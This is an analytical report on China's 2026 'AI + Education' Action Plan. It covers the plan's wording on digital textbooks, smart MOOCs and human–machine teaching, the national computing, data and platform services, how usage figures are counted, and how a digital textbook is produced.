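# Digital textbooks, smart MOOCs and human–machine teaching in China's 2026 AI and education plan

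## What the April 2026 plan says and what it builds on

The "AI + Education" Action Plan is a Chinese government programme for bringing artificial intelligence into teaching, research and school administration by 2030. The Ministry of Education and four other central bodies issued it in April 2026. The plan has sixteen clauses, and one sentence in clause 12 sets out three aims: to develop digital textbooks on a pilot basis, launch a new generation of smart MOOCs, and build new models in which people and machines teach together.

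A digital textbook is an officially reviewed textbook for use on a screen. It can include media, exercises or AI functions, and its simplest form is a scanned page file. A MOOC (massive open online course) is a course that anyone can join over the internet, usually a series of short videos and quizzes. In a smart MOOC, AI answers, adapts to or converses with each learner. In human–machine teaching, a teacher and an AI system divide the work before, during and after class. *China's AI classroom revolution takes root* (Xinhua, 2026) describes an example at Beijing No. 13 Secondary School. An AI agent (software that carries out a task of several steps) goes through weeks of pupils' results and drafts question sets for different levels, and teachers check and revise them before use. The plan does not define digital textbooks, smart MOOCs or human–machine teaching, so anyone who has to deliver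 one must find a definition elsewhere.

### The wording and its paraphrases

The official Chinese text of the Ministry of Education's *“人工智能+教育”行动计划* (2026) uses a different verb for each aim. The verbs are 试点研发 ("research and develop on a pilot basis") for digital textbooks, 推出 ("bring out") for smart MOOCs and 构建 ("build") for human–machine teaching. Only the textbook aim includes the word "pilot", which in Chinese policy usually means a limited trial before a decision on general use. A trial of a few books would therefore meet that aim, while the MOOC aim requires courses to be made available to learners.

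On teaching, clause 12 goes further than clause 7, in which the same five bodies only call for human–machine teaching models to be explored. But clause 7 is more useful to a school because it lists tasks. Before class, AI helps the teacher analyse students' current level, generate materials and rehearse the lesson. During class, AI systems take part in the teaching and students work with simulated experiments. After class, AI helps with marking, answering questions and tutoring.

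The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, has a full English translation of the Chinese Ministry of Education's *“AI + Education” Action Plan* (2026). The translation uses the terms "digital teaching materials" and "human-computer coordinated teaching models". The Chinese word 教材 covers both textbooks and teaching materials more broadly, so a search of the English text for "textbook" will miss the plan's aim for digital textbooks.

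The five bodies never state that AI will draft the textbooks. The closest passage, in clause 7, covers the automatic generation of "multimodal teaching resources" (text, pictures, sound and video) for teachers preparing lessons. Clause 2 covers a different kind of book: course materials about AI for university students, which authors are to compile for each discipline. China Daily, in *China aims to build an AI literacy system* (2026), reported that clause 2 requires universities to "develop subject-specific textbooks". That is a fair paraphrase, but a reader could easily confuse these books with the digital textbooks in clause 12. For example, a printed introduction to AI for law students would meet clause 2 but would not contribute to the digital textbook pilot.

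Most press accounts passed over textbooks and MOOCs. *China moves to bring AI into classrooms as it accelerates digital push* (2026), published by the state news agency Xinhua on the day the plan came out, concentrated on AI lessons, marking and teacher examinations and mentioned neither. *China to include AI in teacher exams and transform education system* (2026), from the state broadcaster's international channel, CGTN, closely followed clause 7 and its division into work before, during and after class. CSET's summary of the *“AI + Education” Action Plan* opens with the siting of new schools, the choice of university majors, research agents and "classroom surveillance of teachers and students". Clause 7 does provide for AI analysis of classroom behaviour, with better teaching as its stated purpose.

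Clause 12 of the April 2026 plan lists smart MOOCs, digital textbooks and virtual experiments as three separate items. The Open University of China, a distance-learning institution, merges them in its digest of digital learning resources, *数字化学习资源建设动态追踪*, which describes smart MOOCs that incorporate digital textbooks and virtual experiments. The difference matters because the State Council, China's cabinet, treats the making of textbooks as a power of the state in its education plan for 2026–2030, *教育发展“十五五”规划* (2026). An office that followed the digest could embed reading material in a MOOC, count it as a digital textbook, and never send it through the review that makes a textbook official.

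Xinhua's *China pioneers AI-driven education as world seeks new schooling models* (August 2026) described the plan as a "pivot from pilot projects and isolated trials to system-wide deployment". That may be reasonable for the plan as a whole, given how often it mentions covering every stage and setting of education. But it is wrong for digital textbooks, which the official wording puts at the pilot stage.

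### What an action plan obliges anyone to do

Ministries use action plans to turn a broad decision from above into tasks for the offices below them. The ministry already used this form in 2018 for its AI plan for universities, which CSET translated as *Artificial Intelligence Action Plan for Institutions of Higher Education*. That plan opens with a list of addressees, starting with the provincial education departments, and its stated purpose is to implement a 2017 State Council plan.

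The 2026 document is an official notice (通知), numbered 教科信〔2026〕1号, and is neither a law nor a regulation. It is dated 2 April 2026, and the ministry posted it on its website on 10 April, the day of its press conference. Some accounts, including the Open University's digest and Caixin's *China Unveils National ‘AI+Education’ Plan to Transform Classrooms by 2030* (2026), give 8 April. CSET's translators list that as the day the web document was generated, which probably explains the discrepancy.

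The five issuers are the Ministry of Education, the National Development and Reform Commission (the state's planning body), the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the Ministry of Science and Technology, and the National Data Administration. The last part of the plan divides the work among their branches of government:

| Who | Task |
|---|---|
| Education departments | Write action plans and coordinate the work |
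| Development and reform departments | Coordinate overall and support projects that meet requirements |
| Science and technology departments | Arrange research in key fields |
| Industry and data departments | Give policy support, promote open source and make data systems connect |
| Provinces, cities and schools | Put "AI + education" into their development plans, write implementation plans to suit their own conditions, and run demonstrations |

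Clause 12 does not assign the three aims to anyone. Its Chinese text has no grammatical subject, which leaves open whether the ministry, a province, a university or a publisher should develop the pilot textbooks. The drafters were more specific in clause 10, under which the state itself organises the development of large AI models for education so that localities and universities do not each build their own.

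The plan is less binding in Chinese than its English translation suggests. The translation uses "shall" in almost every sentence, while most of the Chinese sentences have only bare verbs, and many begin with "encourage" or "explore". The instruction to localities and schools is firmer, since it includes 要 ("must" or "should"). They have to write their own plans but have wide latitude over the content. The text sets no penalty for a province that does little.

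The plan applies pressure in other ways. The five bodies want regular supervision based on usage data, and publicity for good practice. Clause 5 adds AI to the teaching qualification exams and creates a smart education category in national and provincial teaching awards, which gives individual teachers and universities a reason to take part. The planning departments' support for approved projects is probably an incentive too.

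The State Council reinforced the April plan with an education plan dated 22 June 2026 and addressed to all provincial governments and central ministries. The June plan orders an "AI + education" action and research into new teaching models, and requires the ministry to set up regular monitoring of the country's progress in education. Xinhua reports in *China pledges to build strong educational system in 15th Five-Year Plan period* (2026) that the plan was published on 29 June. It mentions neither digital textbooks nor MOOCs, so the authority for those still comes from the ministries' notice. It repeats the general requirement that public spending on education stay above 4% of gross domestic product, but earmarks nothing for AI.

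### The goals for 2030 and the gaps

The five bodies want the deep integration of AI and education to have "basically taken shape" by 2030. AI education should be part of every stage of schooling and reach the wider public, and universities and colleges should produce more and better-trained AI specialists. Teaching, research and administration should undergo "systemic transformation". The underlying computing and data should become more efficient, and the use of AI more inclusive and safer. The five bodies also expect to have applications that other places can copy, and global influence that ranks China among the leading countries.

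These goals are all qualitative, and none mentions textbooks or MOOCs. The closest goal to human–machine teaching is the transformation of teaching models, which has no stated measure.

The document lacks many details that anyone planning or auditing the work would need. It contains no budget, although clause 14 supports buying services and combining government, university and company money. It does not specify the number of digital textbooks or smart MOOCs, the subjects or year groups for the textbook pilots, or any supplier. It sets no deadline before 2030 for the first textbook or course, and no test of whether students learn more from either, beyond a general commitment in clause 13 to assess the effects of technology on education. Under this wording, a ministry with one pilot textbook and a handful of new courses in 2030 could reasonably claim to have done what it promised.

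Such gaps are not unusual in a document that lower levels of government are meant to fill in, and they leave room to drop a textbook format that fails its trial. They also mean that the plan's success depends on later documents.

### The documents behind the plan

The plan's opening sentence cites two documents as its basis. One is the outline for building China into a leading country in education by 2035, which covers 2024–2035. China launched it on 19 January 2025, according to the Australian Department of Education, whose brief lists a National Digital University among the new measures. The other is the State Council's 2025 "opinions" (guidance from a higher body to lower ones) on the "AI+" initiative, the government's drive to apply AI across the economy and society. The outline sets the long-term strategy, while the opinions give ministries an immediate instruction to apply AI in a range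 of fields, including education.

That sentence does not cite a third document, which is closer to the subject of clause 12. In April 2025 the ministry and eight other departments issued opinions on speeding up the digitalisation of education. The Shandong education research institute, in *教育改革资讯* (2026), lists their five parts: the national platform (the ministry's public website and app for courses, textbooks and AI tools), AI in the reform of education, international influence, supporting conditions and security. Wuhan University's *China issues guidelines to accelerate education digitalization* (2025) adds that the nine departments encouraged governments and schools to develop good digital courses and improve their systems for curricula and textbooks. China Daily's *New guideline stresses on AI-based education* (2025) reports that Zhou Dawang, who heads the ministry's department of science,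 technology and informatisation, presented the opinions to the press. He presented the action plan a year later.

The combination in clause 12 also has a forerunner in a 2025 white paper on smart education, which China Daily covered. The white paper outlined "future learning centers" on digital platforms that connect MOOCs, virtual laboratories and smart textbooks. Clause 12 also mentions future learning centres, and the same three resources appear a sentence or two later.

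At the April 2026 press conference, Zhou said the plan grew out of earlier trials. Chen Quan (2026), in *教育部:智能科学与技术一级学科硕博士授权点已近2000个*, reports that Zhou listed a ministry programme on AI in education from 2024, a new version of the national platform in 2025, and pilots in more than 30 provinces, cities and universities. In 2025 the ministry also selected 23 AI models for education and 14 for particular academic fields, as part of an effort to build what Zhou called three-way teaching by "teacher, machine and student".

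Some local authorities published plans before the national one. Henan's education department issued a three-year plan with almost the same name, *河南省“人工智能+教育”三年行动计划（2025-2027年）* (2025), on 28 March 2025, a full year earlier. South China Normal University's (2025) own plan for 2025–2027, written that October, cites the outline, the "AI+" opinions and the nine departments' opinions together. Central and provincial policy thus influence each other, and a province's plan from before April 2026 may already cover part of clause 12.

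### Figures since April 2026

By early December 2026 the ministry had followed the plan with more specific documents, but the reports on them contain no target for any of the three aims. A special-education plan issued by seven departments in August proposes human–machine teaching with AI learning companions and AI-assisted teachers, including lessons at home for children with severe disabilities. A ministry official conceded that digital work in special education was still at an early stage, as Xinhua reported in *China to explore AI-powered solutions for special education* (2026). A framework issued on 30 November includes students' AI literacy in the assessment of schools. For junior high schools it focuses on practice in working with AI, according to Xinhua's *China incorporates students' AI literacy into education quality assessment* (2026). The framework measures students' competence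 rather than how many teachers share lessons with an AI system.

Several provinces have written implementation plans. In Heilongjiang, eight departments set goals for 2027 and 2030. According to TMTPost's *《黑龙江省推进“人工智能+教育”行动方案》出台*, the 2030 goals repeat whole phrases from the national plan and end with the province's own "Longjiang paradigm". For 2027, the departments promise a growing supply of digital resources but give no figure. Yunnan's goals for 2030 also contain no figures, as reported in Yicai's *云南：到2030年实现人工智能通识教育全学段覆盖* (2026).

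Gansu, a poorer province in the north-west, went further in September. Five provincial departments, close counterparts of the five national bodies, issued a plan for 2026–2030 with numerical targets. Yin Xiaojun (2026) reported in *甘肃发布“人工智能+教育”行动计划* that by 2030 human–machine teaching should cover practically all teachers, and students should routinely use AI learning companions. Each year, an AI system is to diagnose the classroom teaching of more than 10,000 young teachers online. The province also plans about 200 provincial-level "smart courses" over the same five years. Su Jiaying (2026), in *甘肃发布“人工智能+教育”行动计划*, gives the milestones for 2028: at least two pilots that each cover a whole city or prefecture, at least 45 schools as bases for AI education, and at least 1,000 documented cases of use.

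Gansu's target of 200 is for 智慧课程 ("smart courses"), whereas the national plan uses the term 智慧慕课 ("smart MOOCs"), so a course open only to one university's own students could count towards the 200. Neither Yin nor Su gives a threshold for coverage, so a teacher who uses software to mark one exercise a term might count the same as one who uses it to plan every lesson. The 2028 goal of a complete set of textbooks refers to books for AI lessons, and neither reporter mentions a figure for digital textbooks. Gansu's easiest targets to check are those for equipment. By 2030, the province aims to have an education network with a bandwidth of 40G and at least 100P of cloud computing, where P stands for a thousand trillion calculations a second.

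## The shared computing, data and software that schools can draw on

A school needs more than the bandwidth and computing in Gansu's targets before it can use a smart MOOC or an AI teaching assistant. Developers also need text, data and a language model (an AI system that has learned from large amounts of text and answers in ordinary language), and teachers and pupils need a website or app to reach the software. In clauses 10 and 11 of the April 2026 plan, the five issuing bodies undertake to supply all of this nationally. By late 2026 the website was in heavy use and a national data centre for education was working. The computing service, the text collections and a base for trialling new applications seem to have still been at the planning or building stage.

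### Computing power

Clause 10 provides for a national education computing service that would pool computing power, data, models and software tools for users that pay for computing directly, such as universities that train models and publishers that add AI functions to textbooks. Few schools will rent AI chips themselves. When a pupil asks an AI agent a question, the computation runs in a data centre, and the agent's supplier normally pays for it and passes on the cost.

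The five bodies want the China Education and Research Network (CERNET) to link universities' computers with company computers, the national computing hubs (large groups of data centres) and "computing training grounds", a term they don't define. The shared computers would include ordinary servers, supercomputers for scientific simulation, and machines with specialised chips for training and running AI models. The ministry manages CERNET, and Tsinghua University and other leading universities operate it. The network consists of a national backbone, regional and provincial networks, and campus networks.

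The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, describes how these services generally work in *智能算力服务研究报告* (2026). Users reach the service online through one interface, whatever chips it runs on, and the operator meters their use. A state scheme for linking computing centres, *国家算力互联互通节点建设方案*, sets out the steps. The owner of a machine registers it and receives a standard label for it. Connecting software adapts to each supplier's system so that the operator can see what is available. A user then enters requirements, and the selection system recommends machines and a route for the data. Other systems monitor the job's operation and security.

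Under such an arrangement, a university in Lanzhou without spare AI chips could adapt a model for school physics on a company's machines in another province and receive the result over CERNET. The state scheme has one national node, with regional and industry nodes beneath it. An education service would fit the description of an industry node, but clause 10 does not designate it as one.

China as a whole has plenty of computing power. The news site Huanqiu puts the country's AI computing at 1.88 million P at the end of March 2026. Gansu's target of 100P is less than 1/18,000 of that. Huanqiu also reports that signals between the eight national hubs take at most about 20 milliseconds, fast enough for a conversation with an AI tutor. In Zhengzhou, one state site for scientific computing had 60,000 Chinese-made AI chips by April, according to Xinhua's *China activates its largest scientific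 intelligent computing cluster* (2026).

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology lists mixed hardware across regions, bottlenecks in moving data, and the matching of supply with demand as obstacles to sharing computing power. Software written for one maker's chips may need rework before it runs on another's. The government's plan for connecting public computing, *算力互联互通行动计划*, sets a 2028 target for basic nationwide links on common standards. An education service that relies on those links could therefore remain patchy for much of the plan's duration.

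Clause 10 gives no operator, price or opening date for the education computing service. Chen Quan's account of the ministry's April press conference does not include the service among the achievements Zhou Dawang listed. In the meantime, the five bodies encourage provincial education departments to use the general national computing network, which serves all industries.

### Text collections and the National Education Big Data Center

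Clause 10 covers two kinds of data. The first is text for training models, and the five bodies want national collections of it for political education, school and university subjects, and scientific research. The second is records about schools, staff and students, which officials need and the National Education Big Data Center handles.

The text collections were still to be built in June 2026, when the State Council's education plan for 2026–2030 called for building and using "new" national collections. The five bodies also encourage localities and universities to make their own specialised datasets. They do not say who may use the national collections, on what terms, or whether textbook publishers will have to contribute. Those terms matter to publishers because a textbook that anyone can use to train a model may lose some of its commercial value.

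The data centre is further along. Zhou announced it in January 2024, and the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to build national big data center for digital education* (2024) reports that it was to have platforms for managing data, supplying algorithms and sharing computing power. The platform for sharing computing power seems to be a forerunner of the computing service in clause 10, although the five bodies do not connect the two. By December 2025 the centre was linked to 32 provincial education departments and over a thousand universities, according to the Chinese Ministry of Education's *Education Digitalization Unveils Its “Progress Report”* (2026).

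The ministry's examples of the centre's use are all administrative. Officials use it to track indicators for universities, receive early warnings about their performance and forecast the school-age population. Wuhan University of Technology combined data from three central bodies to find students in financial difficulty and paid aid discreetly into their accounts. Under clause 10, the centre is to grow into a network across departments, regions and platforms, updated regularly from sources that include journals and terminal devices. If those devices include pupils' tablets, the centre would start to receive data on learning as well as administration, and would have a much larger duty to protect privacy.

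### Education models

An education model is a language model adapted to teaching, a subject or a stage of schooling. Under clause 10, developers of the national models for each stage are to improve the models' reasoning, safety and agreement with approved values. Localities and universities would then build applications on these models.

One aim of developing the models centrally is to avoid "resource waste and low-level redundant development", in CSET's translation. Training a model is expensive, and if thirty provinces each trained a similar one, they would pay for the same work thirty times and probably get weaker models.

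The plan includes a promise of national models for each stage of education, but clause 10 sets no date for them. The 23 education models and 14 subject models that the ministry selected in 2025 do not by themselves fulfil that promise. For now, a province that wants a model has to choose among existing ones.

### The national platform

The national platform is the part of this shared system that teachers can already use. The ministry opened it in March 2022, and it is free. It has sections for schools, vocational education, higher education and lifelong learning. The schools section, called 国家中小学智慧教育平台, has its own statistics, which reports often mix with those of the whole platform.

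By the ministry's count, the whole platform had over 130,000 resources for schools, 12,500 vocational courses and 145,000 higher education courses at the end of 2025. The higher education figure is more than four times the 31,000 good-quality online courses that the ministry counted in a May 2025 white paper, as summarised by NetEase's *每日一词*. A change in what the ministry counts probably explains part of the increase.

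Li Ping (2026) reports in *聚力数字赋能 共育时代新苗* that the schools section had grown to over 140,000 resources by August 2026. These include electronic copies of the current textbooks for the national curriculum, lesson materials for 702 volumes in 76 textbook editions, and nearly 30,000 exercises with solutions. Because teachers can already read textbooks on screen for free, a publisher with a new digital textbook will have to offer more than that.

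In 2025 the ministry launched version 2.0 of the platform, the "intelligent" version. Another new version followed in March 2026, according to China Daily's *全球人工智能教育服务平台* (2026). In May the ministry added a global AI education service, a lifelong learning centre and a community for learners of Chinese. Chen Quan (2026) reports in *2026年世界数字教育大会将发布《全球数字教育发展指数(2026年)》等八项成果* that these are for learners in all countries, so the May upgrade probably changed little for Chinese classrooms. Clause 11 orders further work on personalised recommendations of materials, automated handling of services and data analysis, which would matter more in those classrooms.

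Officials know the platform has weaknesses. In July the ministry held a meeting with the 21 provinces that are piloting deeper use of it. Zheng Chi (2026), in *国家智慧教育平台全面深化应用试点推进会召开*, reports that the provinces were urged to confront "common and recurring problems", but does not say what these were.

### What the usage figures count

The published figures for use of the platform are very large, but they measure different things. The table lists the ministry's figures, Li's figures for the schools section, and figures from two provinces. The provincial figures come from Zhang (2026), *海南国家中小学智慧教育平台应用总量超24亿次*, and the Ningxia education department (2026), *人人可享，处处可达！*.

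| Figure | Covers | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 178 million registered users, December 2025 (ministry) | Whole platform | Accounts, whether or not their owners still use them |
| 72.6 billion visits, December 2025 (ministry) | Whole platform | Almost certainly page views since the launch |
| 52 million visits a day, December 2025 (ministry) | Whole platform | Apparently the same total, averaged over the days since the launch |
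| 25.26 million teachers and 109 million students and other learners, August 2026 (Li) | Schools section | People the platform "serves", with no stated period or minimum use |
| 2.441 billion uses, September 2026 (Zhang) | Schools section, Hainan only | Actions on the platform |
| 9.6 million uses, June 2026 (Ningxia education department) | Ningxia's own AI learning companion | Occasions of use, so one pupil can count many times |

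An auditor would most need the number of active users, meaning how many different people used the platform in a given week or month, but none of these figures measures that.

Two comparisons suggest that "visits" means page views. The ministry's white paper gave a total of 61.3 billion page views by April 2025, and the 72.6 billion visits counted by December look like the next figure in the same series. Dividing 72.6 billion by the 1,373 days since the launch also gives just under 53 million, which matches the daily average. If visits are page views, a teacher who opens twenty pages to prepare one lesson adds twenty to the total, and the platform has had about three page views a day for every ten accounts it now has. Between April and December 2025 the daily rate was at most about 46 million, slightly below the long-run average, though that period includes the summer holiday.

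Newspapers can unintentionally report registered accounts as users. Zou (2026), in *Chinese e-platform pushing AI education globally*, reported that the platform "now serves" more than 178 million users, but the ministry had referred to registrations.

Zhang also gives Hainan's figures per head, at about 11,700 uses for each teacher and 339 for each student. These must be counts of small actions, and the platform seems to be mainly a tool for teachers there. Hainan ranked first in the country for use by teachers. Such rankings give local officials a reason to encourage clicks, whether or not lessons improve.

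### The AI tools on the platform

The platform has an AI testing area (AI试验场), where teachers and students can try AI tools. Its best-known agent for schools is Yuxiaomiao (育小苗, roughly "raising little seedlings"). Li describes Yuxiaomiao as a learning partner for children, alongside other tools that prompt them to think, diagnose their difficulties and let them practise English pronunciation. In April, Zhou presented Yuxiaomiao as a way to fit teaching to each pupil, but in Chen's account he gave no user numbers or results.

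One of the teachers' tools turns a topic into a structured lesson plan, with suggestions for pupils at different levels. Another turns abstract ideas into interactive animations. The question bank assembles exercises by topic and difficulty, and for English and programming it can also write new questions. Some of the platform's functions use a knowledge graph, a map of a subject whose links show how ideas depend on each other. If a pupil fails at fractions, the software can follow the links back to division and offer exercises on that first.

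In August 2026 the platform's schools section had 19 AI tools connected directly and another 59 application systems available through pages run by provinces and cities. The ministry's earlier figure of "more than 60" tools covered the whole platform and included tools without AI, so it can't be compared with the August figures to tell whether the number has risen. The ministry checks the safety of models and tools before they go on the platform.

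Universities also have their own supply of shared software. The World Digital Education Alliance's *2026世界数字教育大会资料汇编* (2026) records that a first batch of agents for higher education was released in May. It also describes an "app supermarket" at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, and some of its apps have spread to more than 1,100 institutions in China and abroad. A good tool can therefore reach many users without being on the national platform.

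### The trial base and the selection of agents

Clause 11 provides for a national base for trialling AI applications in education (中试基地). In Chinese industry, 中试 is the trial stage between the laboratory and mass production, when a manufacturer tests whether something that worked once will work reliably and at scale. CSET translates 中试基地 as "demonstration base", which suggests a place for displaying products rather than testing them.

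The base is to offer developers public goods, such as maps of the knowledge, abilities and wider competences that students should acquire. A small company could then link its exercises to a shared map instead of paying experts to draw one. Tools from different suppliers could also describe a pupil's progress in the same terms, making it easier for a school to switch between them. These benefits depend on the base offering the maps free or at low cost, and on suppliers using them.

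In April, Zhou said the ministry was planning the base, and in June the State Council listed it as something to build. Neither gave a location, an operator or a date. Until the base opens, a developer who needs a trial has to arrange one directly with schools.

Clause 11 also gives only an outline of how AI agents will get onto the national platform. The authorities are to set up a system for assessing what AI applications can do, select agents for different roles and situations, and put the best on the platform. An agent that helps teachers mark essays would presumably compete with other marking agents rather than with a learning companion for six-year-olds. The clause leaves open who judges, how much weight they give to learning results, whether suppliers are paid, and how an agent loses its place if it performs badly. Assessors could use the standard for AI education systems that the World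 Digital Education Alliance published in May, but clause 11 does not refer to it.

The five bodies also want a learning community where teachers and students share open courses, contribute text, test models and create applications together. An alliance led by Tsinghua University already supports an early version, the Qiwu learning community (启悟学习社区), which Zhou described as a way to bring teachers and students into open-source work.

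### Using the national layer, building or renting

Each province has to decide how much of this to take from the central government. The national platform's textbooks, courses and tools are free, and the ministry has already checked the tools, so a poor or rural district gets the same materials as Beijing without hiring programmers. But a province that relies on the national services does not control when they become available, and the computing service and the national models have no opening dates. A tool made for the whole country may also fit a province's own examinations badly.

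Provinces that build their own software can adapt it to local needs and decide when to change it. Shanghai has gone furthest in doing this. Its Institute of Teacher Education invited bids in May 2026 for support services for AI-assisted teaching (*数智教学应用支持服务*), with a ceiling of 17 million yuan. In June it sought technical support for the city's education platform (*上海智慧教育平台2026年技术支持服务*). The Institute of Education in Shanghai's Minhang District (2026) also put out a tender that spring for a system of teaching agents. In July the city launched another platform, for AI education, which combines cloud computing, classroom devices and models, according to Yicai's *全国首个国际智慧教育平台落地上海* (2026).

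A Minhang teacher may therefore have national, city and district systems to choose from. The tenders do not prove that these systems do the same job, but a province with less money than Shanghai should check for overlap before copying the arrangement.

The warning about duplication in clause 10 applies only to education models. In the same clause the five bodies encourage local datasets, and in clause 11 they invite many parties to create applications. A province can therefore build a homework tool for its own textbooks, but training a general education model from scratch would go against the plan, and the national model might overtake the province's own.

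Renting suits needs that change quickly, and it leaves the supplier with the ageing machines. According to Ye Qing (2026), in *全国高校首个GPGPU千卡集群即将落地*, Yu Zhe, who runs the chip maker Hygon's education business, argues that popular AI applications now change faster than universities can plan their computing. Yu was promoting a thousand-chip cluster that Hygon had built with Tongji University, but the point supports renting at least as well. The drawbacks of renting are ongoing fees and the difficulty of changing supplier. If a company holds years of pupils' records in its own format, a province may be unable to afford to switch.

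Ningxia, a small region in the north-west, combines shared computing, data and software. Its education department has linked its platform to the national one, so teachers and pupils can use both with a single account, and the platforms exchange resources and data. The department has also added its own learning companion and assistants for lesson preparation and marking. One school uses the companion for spoken English. For the school network, the department negotiates prices centrally and rents capacity instead of building it. It also moves idle devices to schools that need them. Its claims of better teaching are weakly supported, because it is describing its own work and offers no comparison with other provinces.

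The arrangement still makes financial sense for most provinces, because they get the common materials free and pay only for what the centre does not supply. Until the national computing service opens, they would do well to keep rental contracts short and require suppliers to hand over all records in a format other systems can read.

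## How to make a digital textbook

The electronic textbooks on the national platform are copies of printed books. A publisher can add videos, automatically marked exercises or an AI assistant, but every addition costs money and gives the editors more to check. Anyone commissioning a digital textbook therefore has to decide first how complex it should be.

### From page copies to AI functions

| Kind | What the learner gets |
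|---|---|
| Page copy | The printed pages on a screen, usually with zoom and bookmarks |
| Print book with linked media | A paper book, plus videos or exercises on a website or app |
| Book designed for the screen | Text, media and exercises in a single digital product |
| Book with AI functions | A screen book with an assistant, personal recommendations or newly generated exercises |

Chen Yonggang (2026), of the People's Medical Publishing House, describes a similar progression from "clone" to "companion" to "integrated" to "intelligent" textbooks in *人工智能背景下出版社数字教材的建设逻辑与实践路径*. In *什麼是數位教科書？*, Li Hanyu of Taiwan's National Academy for Educational Research adds a type in which the publisher supplies a template and teachers create the content. This type would be hard to combine with official review of a schoolbook's text.

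Chinese authors disagree about what counts as a digital textbook. Chen Yonggang defines it as a product that has a Chinese book number and whose makers follow the state's rules for textbooks and publishing. Wu Yonghe, Yan Huan and Chen Yuqing (2023), in *教育数字化转型视域下的新型教材建设及其标准研制*, define it by what it can do, which includes receiving updates and recording how learners use it. A digital copy of a printed book's pages could meet only the first definition, and a teaching website only the second. An auditor will find the first easier to apply, because it is easy to check whether a product has a book number.

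No one seems to have counted China's digital textbooks by kind. In schools, page copies almost certainly dominate, since the national platform offers them for the current national textbooks. They have a long history. Wu Yonghe and colleagues date China's first generation of electronic schoolbooks to 2002. The national curriculum plan for compulsory education has called for work on digital textbooks since 2022, as Li Linhuo and Shen Pingxia (2026) note in *数字教材赋能教育强国建设的价值、图景与实践*. Yet Lei Hao and Yang Chunming (2026) find in *数字时代的教材话语转型* that Chinese textbooks have changed mostly in form.

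University textbooks are probably still mostly print books with linked media. A new introduction to AI for finance students has ten chapters on paper and a set of short videos, which the university presents as a new form of textbook (Sina Shandong, 2026, *山东财经大学《人工智能通识（面向新财经）》教材正式出版*). *教育数字化视域下大学体育数字教材建设探究* (2025) described university digital textbooks in physical education as still at an early, exploratory stage.

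The evidence is thinnest for vocational colleges. *基于知识图谱的高职护理综合实训交互式数字教材建设* (Guo Juan, Chi Xiuwen and Liu Dan, 2024) describes turning a printed nursing textbook into an interactive one. *产教融合背景下高职数字教材开发路径探讨* (Jiang Jing, 2026) calls digital textbooks a new trend. If interactive textbooks are still unusual enough to justify a journal article, most vocational textbooks are probably print with some linked media.

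### Fixing and splitting the text

The ministry does not seem to have a settled production guide for school digital textbooks. In its list of textbook research topics for 2026, it asks researchers to write one, define the books' core features, examine the risks at each stage of production and design a way to evaluate the results. Until that work is finished, publishers need their own procedure. A workable one has eight steps: finalizing the text, splitting it into units, linking the units, adding media, writing exercises, attaching an assistant, testing everything and planning the updates.

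This section uses the example of a chapter on linear equations with one unknown, such as 3x + 5 = 20. Chinese pupils usually first study this topic in their first year of junior high school. All the counts for the chapter are illustrative.

The publisher starts from the approved edition and gives the file a version number. The original typesetting file is better than a scan, because software can miss a minus sign or an exponent when it reads a scan. AI can recognise text, formulas and the table of contents, and flag differences from the printed pages. An editor still has to check every formula against the approved book, because a wrong sign will spread to the exercises and the assistant's answers. Another common problem is that the authors keep revising while the media team works from an older version.

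Some publishers build this structure into their writing software. The Higher Education Press (2024) manual for its authoring platform, *数字教材“云创”平台使用手册*, describes one module for managing media files and another for writing the book, with separate parts for the cover, the description and the copyright page.

If the text is already approved, AI has little to write at this stage, but it can do more for a new vocational or university book. *AI-accelerated End-to-End Framework for Rapid Professional Upskilling* (2026) describes a method for professional training in which AI drafts each chapter to a fixed outline with three to eight learning objectives. Human editors judge whether the draft fits the course plan, and a six-pass revision checklist completes the chapter. The method allows only one new difficulty per section, a rule that would also suit school textbooks.

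Next comes the splitting. Wu Yonghe and colleagues divide a subject into fields, units and individual knowledge points. The equations chapter might have five sections and 24 ideas:

- five on what an equation and its solution are
- three on the properties of equality
- six on the steps of solving
- six on turning a word problem into an equation
- four on common problem types, such as distances and discounts

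Software also cuts the text into perhaps 60 short passages, which the assistant will later search. AI can suggest all these divisions from headings and layout, but the editor must check that no cut separates a rule from its conditions. For example, dividing both sides of an equation by the same number keeps them equal only if that number is not zero. If that condition falls into the next passage, the assistant may give pupils the rule without it.

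### Linking ideas in a knowledge graph

The next step is to link the ideas in a knowledge graph, like the ones some of the national platform's tools use. In the equations chapter, clearing denominators would link back to common multiples and to multiplying both sides by the same number.

*《科学计算与 MATLAB 语言》课程知识图谱的构建* (Li Ziliang and Li Xingchun, 2025) describes a knowledge graph built for one topic in a university course on scientific computing. One neural network picked out key ideas from the text and another identified links between them. The graph had 242 points and 320 links, and covered more than 95% of the topic's core ideas.

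At the same density, the 24 ideas in the equations chapter would have about 32 links. Software might propose 45, and the editor would then delete 15 and add two that the software missed. Another six links would lead back to earlier chapters on fractions, negative numbers and algebraic expressions.

The usual mistake is to assume that one topic depends on another because the two are similar. Problems about distances and problems about discounts appear close together and use similar language, but a pupil can learn either first. Software can easily find loops, in which idea A requires B and B requires A, but a person needs to have taught the subject to see that a plausible link has the order backwards.

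For this reason, people should probably draw up the framework and let software fill it in. For a course on acupuncture channels and points, Wu Yiling, Zhang Jiping and colleagues (2025, *“经络腧穴学”知识图谱AI课程建设*) drew up the framework by hand, and a commercial teaching platform then mapped and displayed the knowledge graph.

The number of points in a knowledge graph is a poor measure of its quality. In *基于知识图谱的机械制造工艺学课程教学资源构建与应用*, Hu Jiabin and Wang Fang (2026) divided a whole course on mechanical manufacturing into just over 300 points, not many more than the 242 for a single computing topic. The small gap may reflect only how finely each team divided its material. Paying by the point would encourage suppliers to divide the same material into smaller points.

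### Media and simulations

The equations chapter could use just six media items: a simulated balance, two short animations and three narrated examples. The pupil takes the same weight off both pans of the balance and sees them stay level. AI can write the program and draft the narration. The editor has to work through the whole topic with the simulation, because a picture that helps pupils at the start can mislead them later. For example, a balance shows 3x + 5 = 20 well, but it can't show −5 because a weight can't be negative.

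*Towards an AI-Augmented Textbook* (2025), by Google's LearnLM Team, describes a system that turns an existing textbook chapter into slides, narrated slides, mind maps, timelines, memory aids, pictures, quizzes and a spoken lesson between a simulated teacher and student. The team tested it on ten chapters, each in three versions for different school levels and interests. Three education experts rated each component, and the experience as a whole averaged over 0.90 out of 1 on every criterion.

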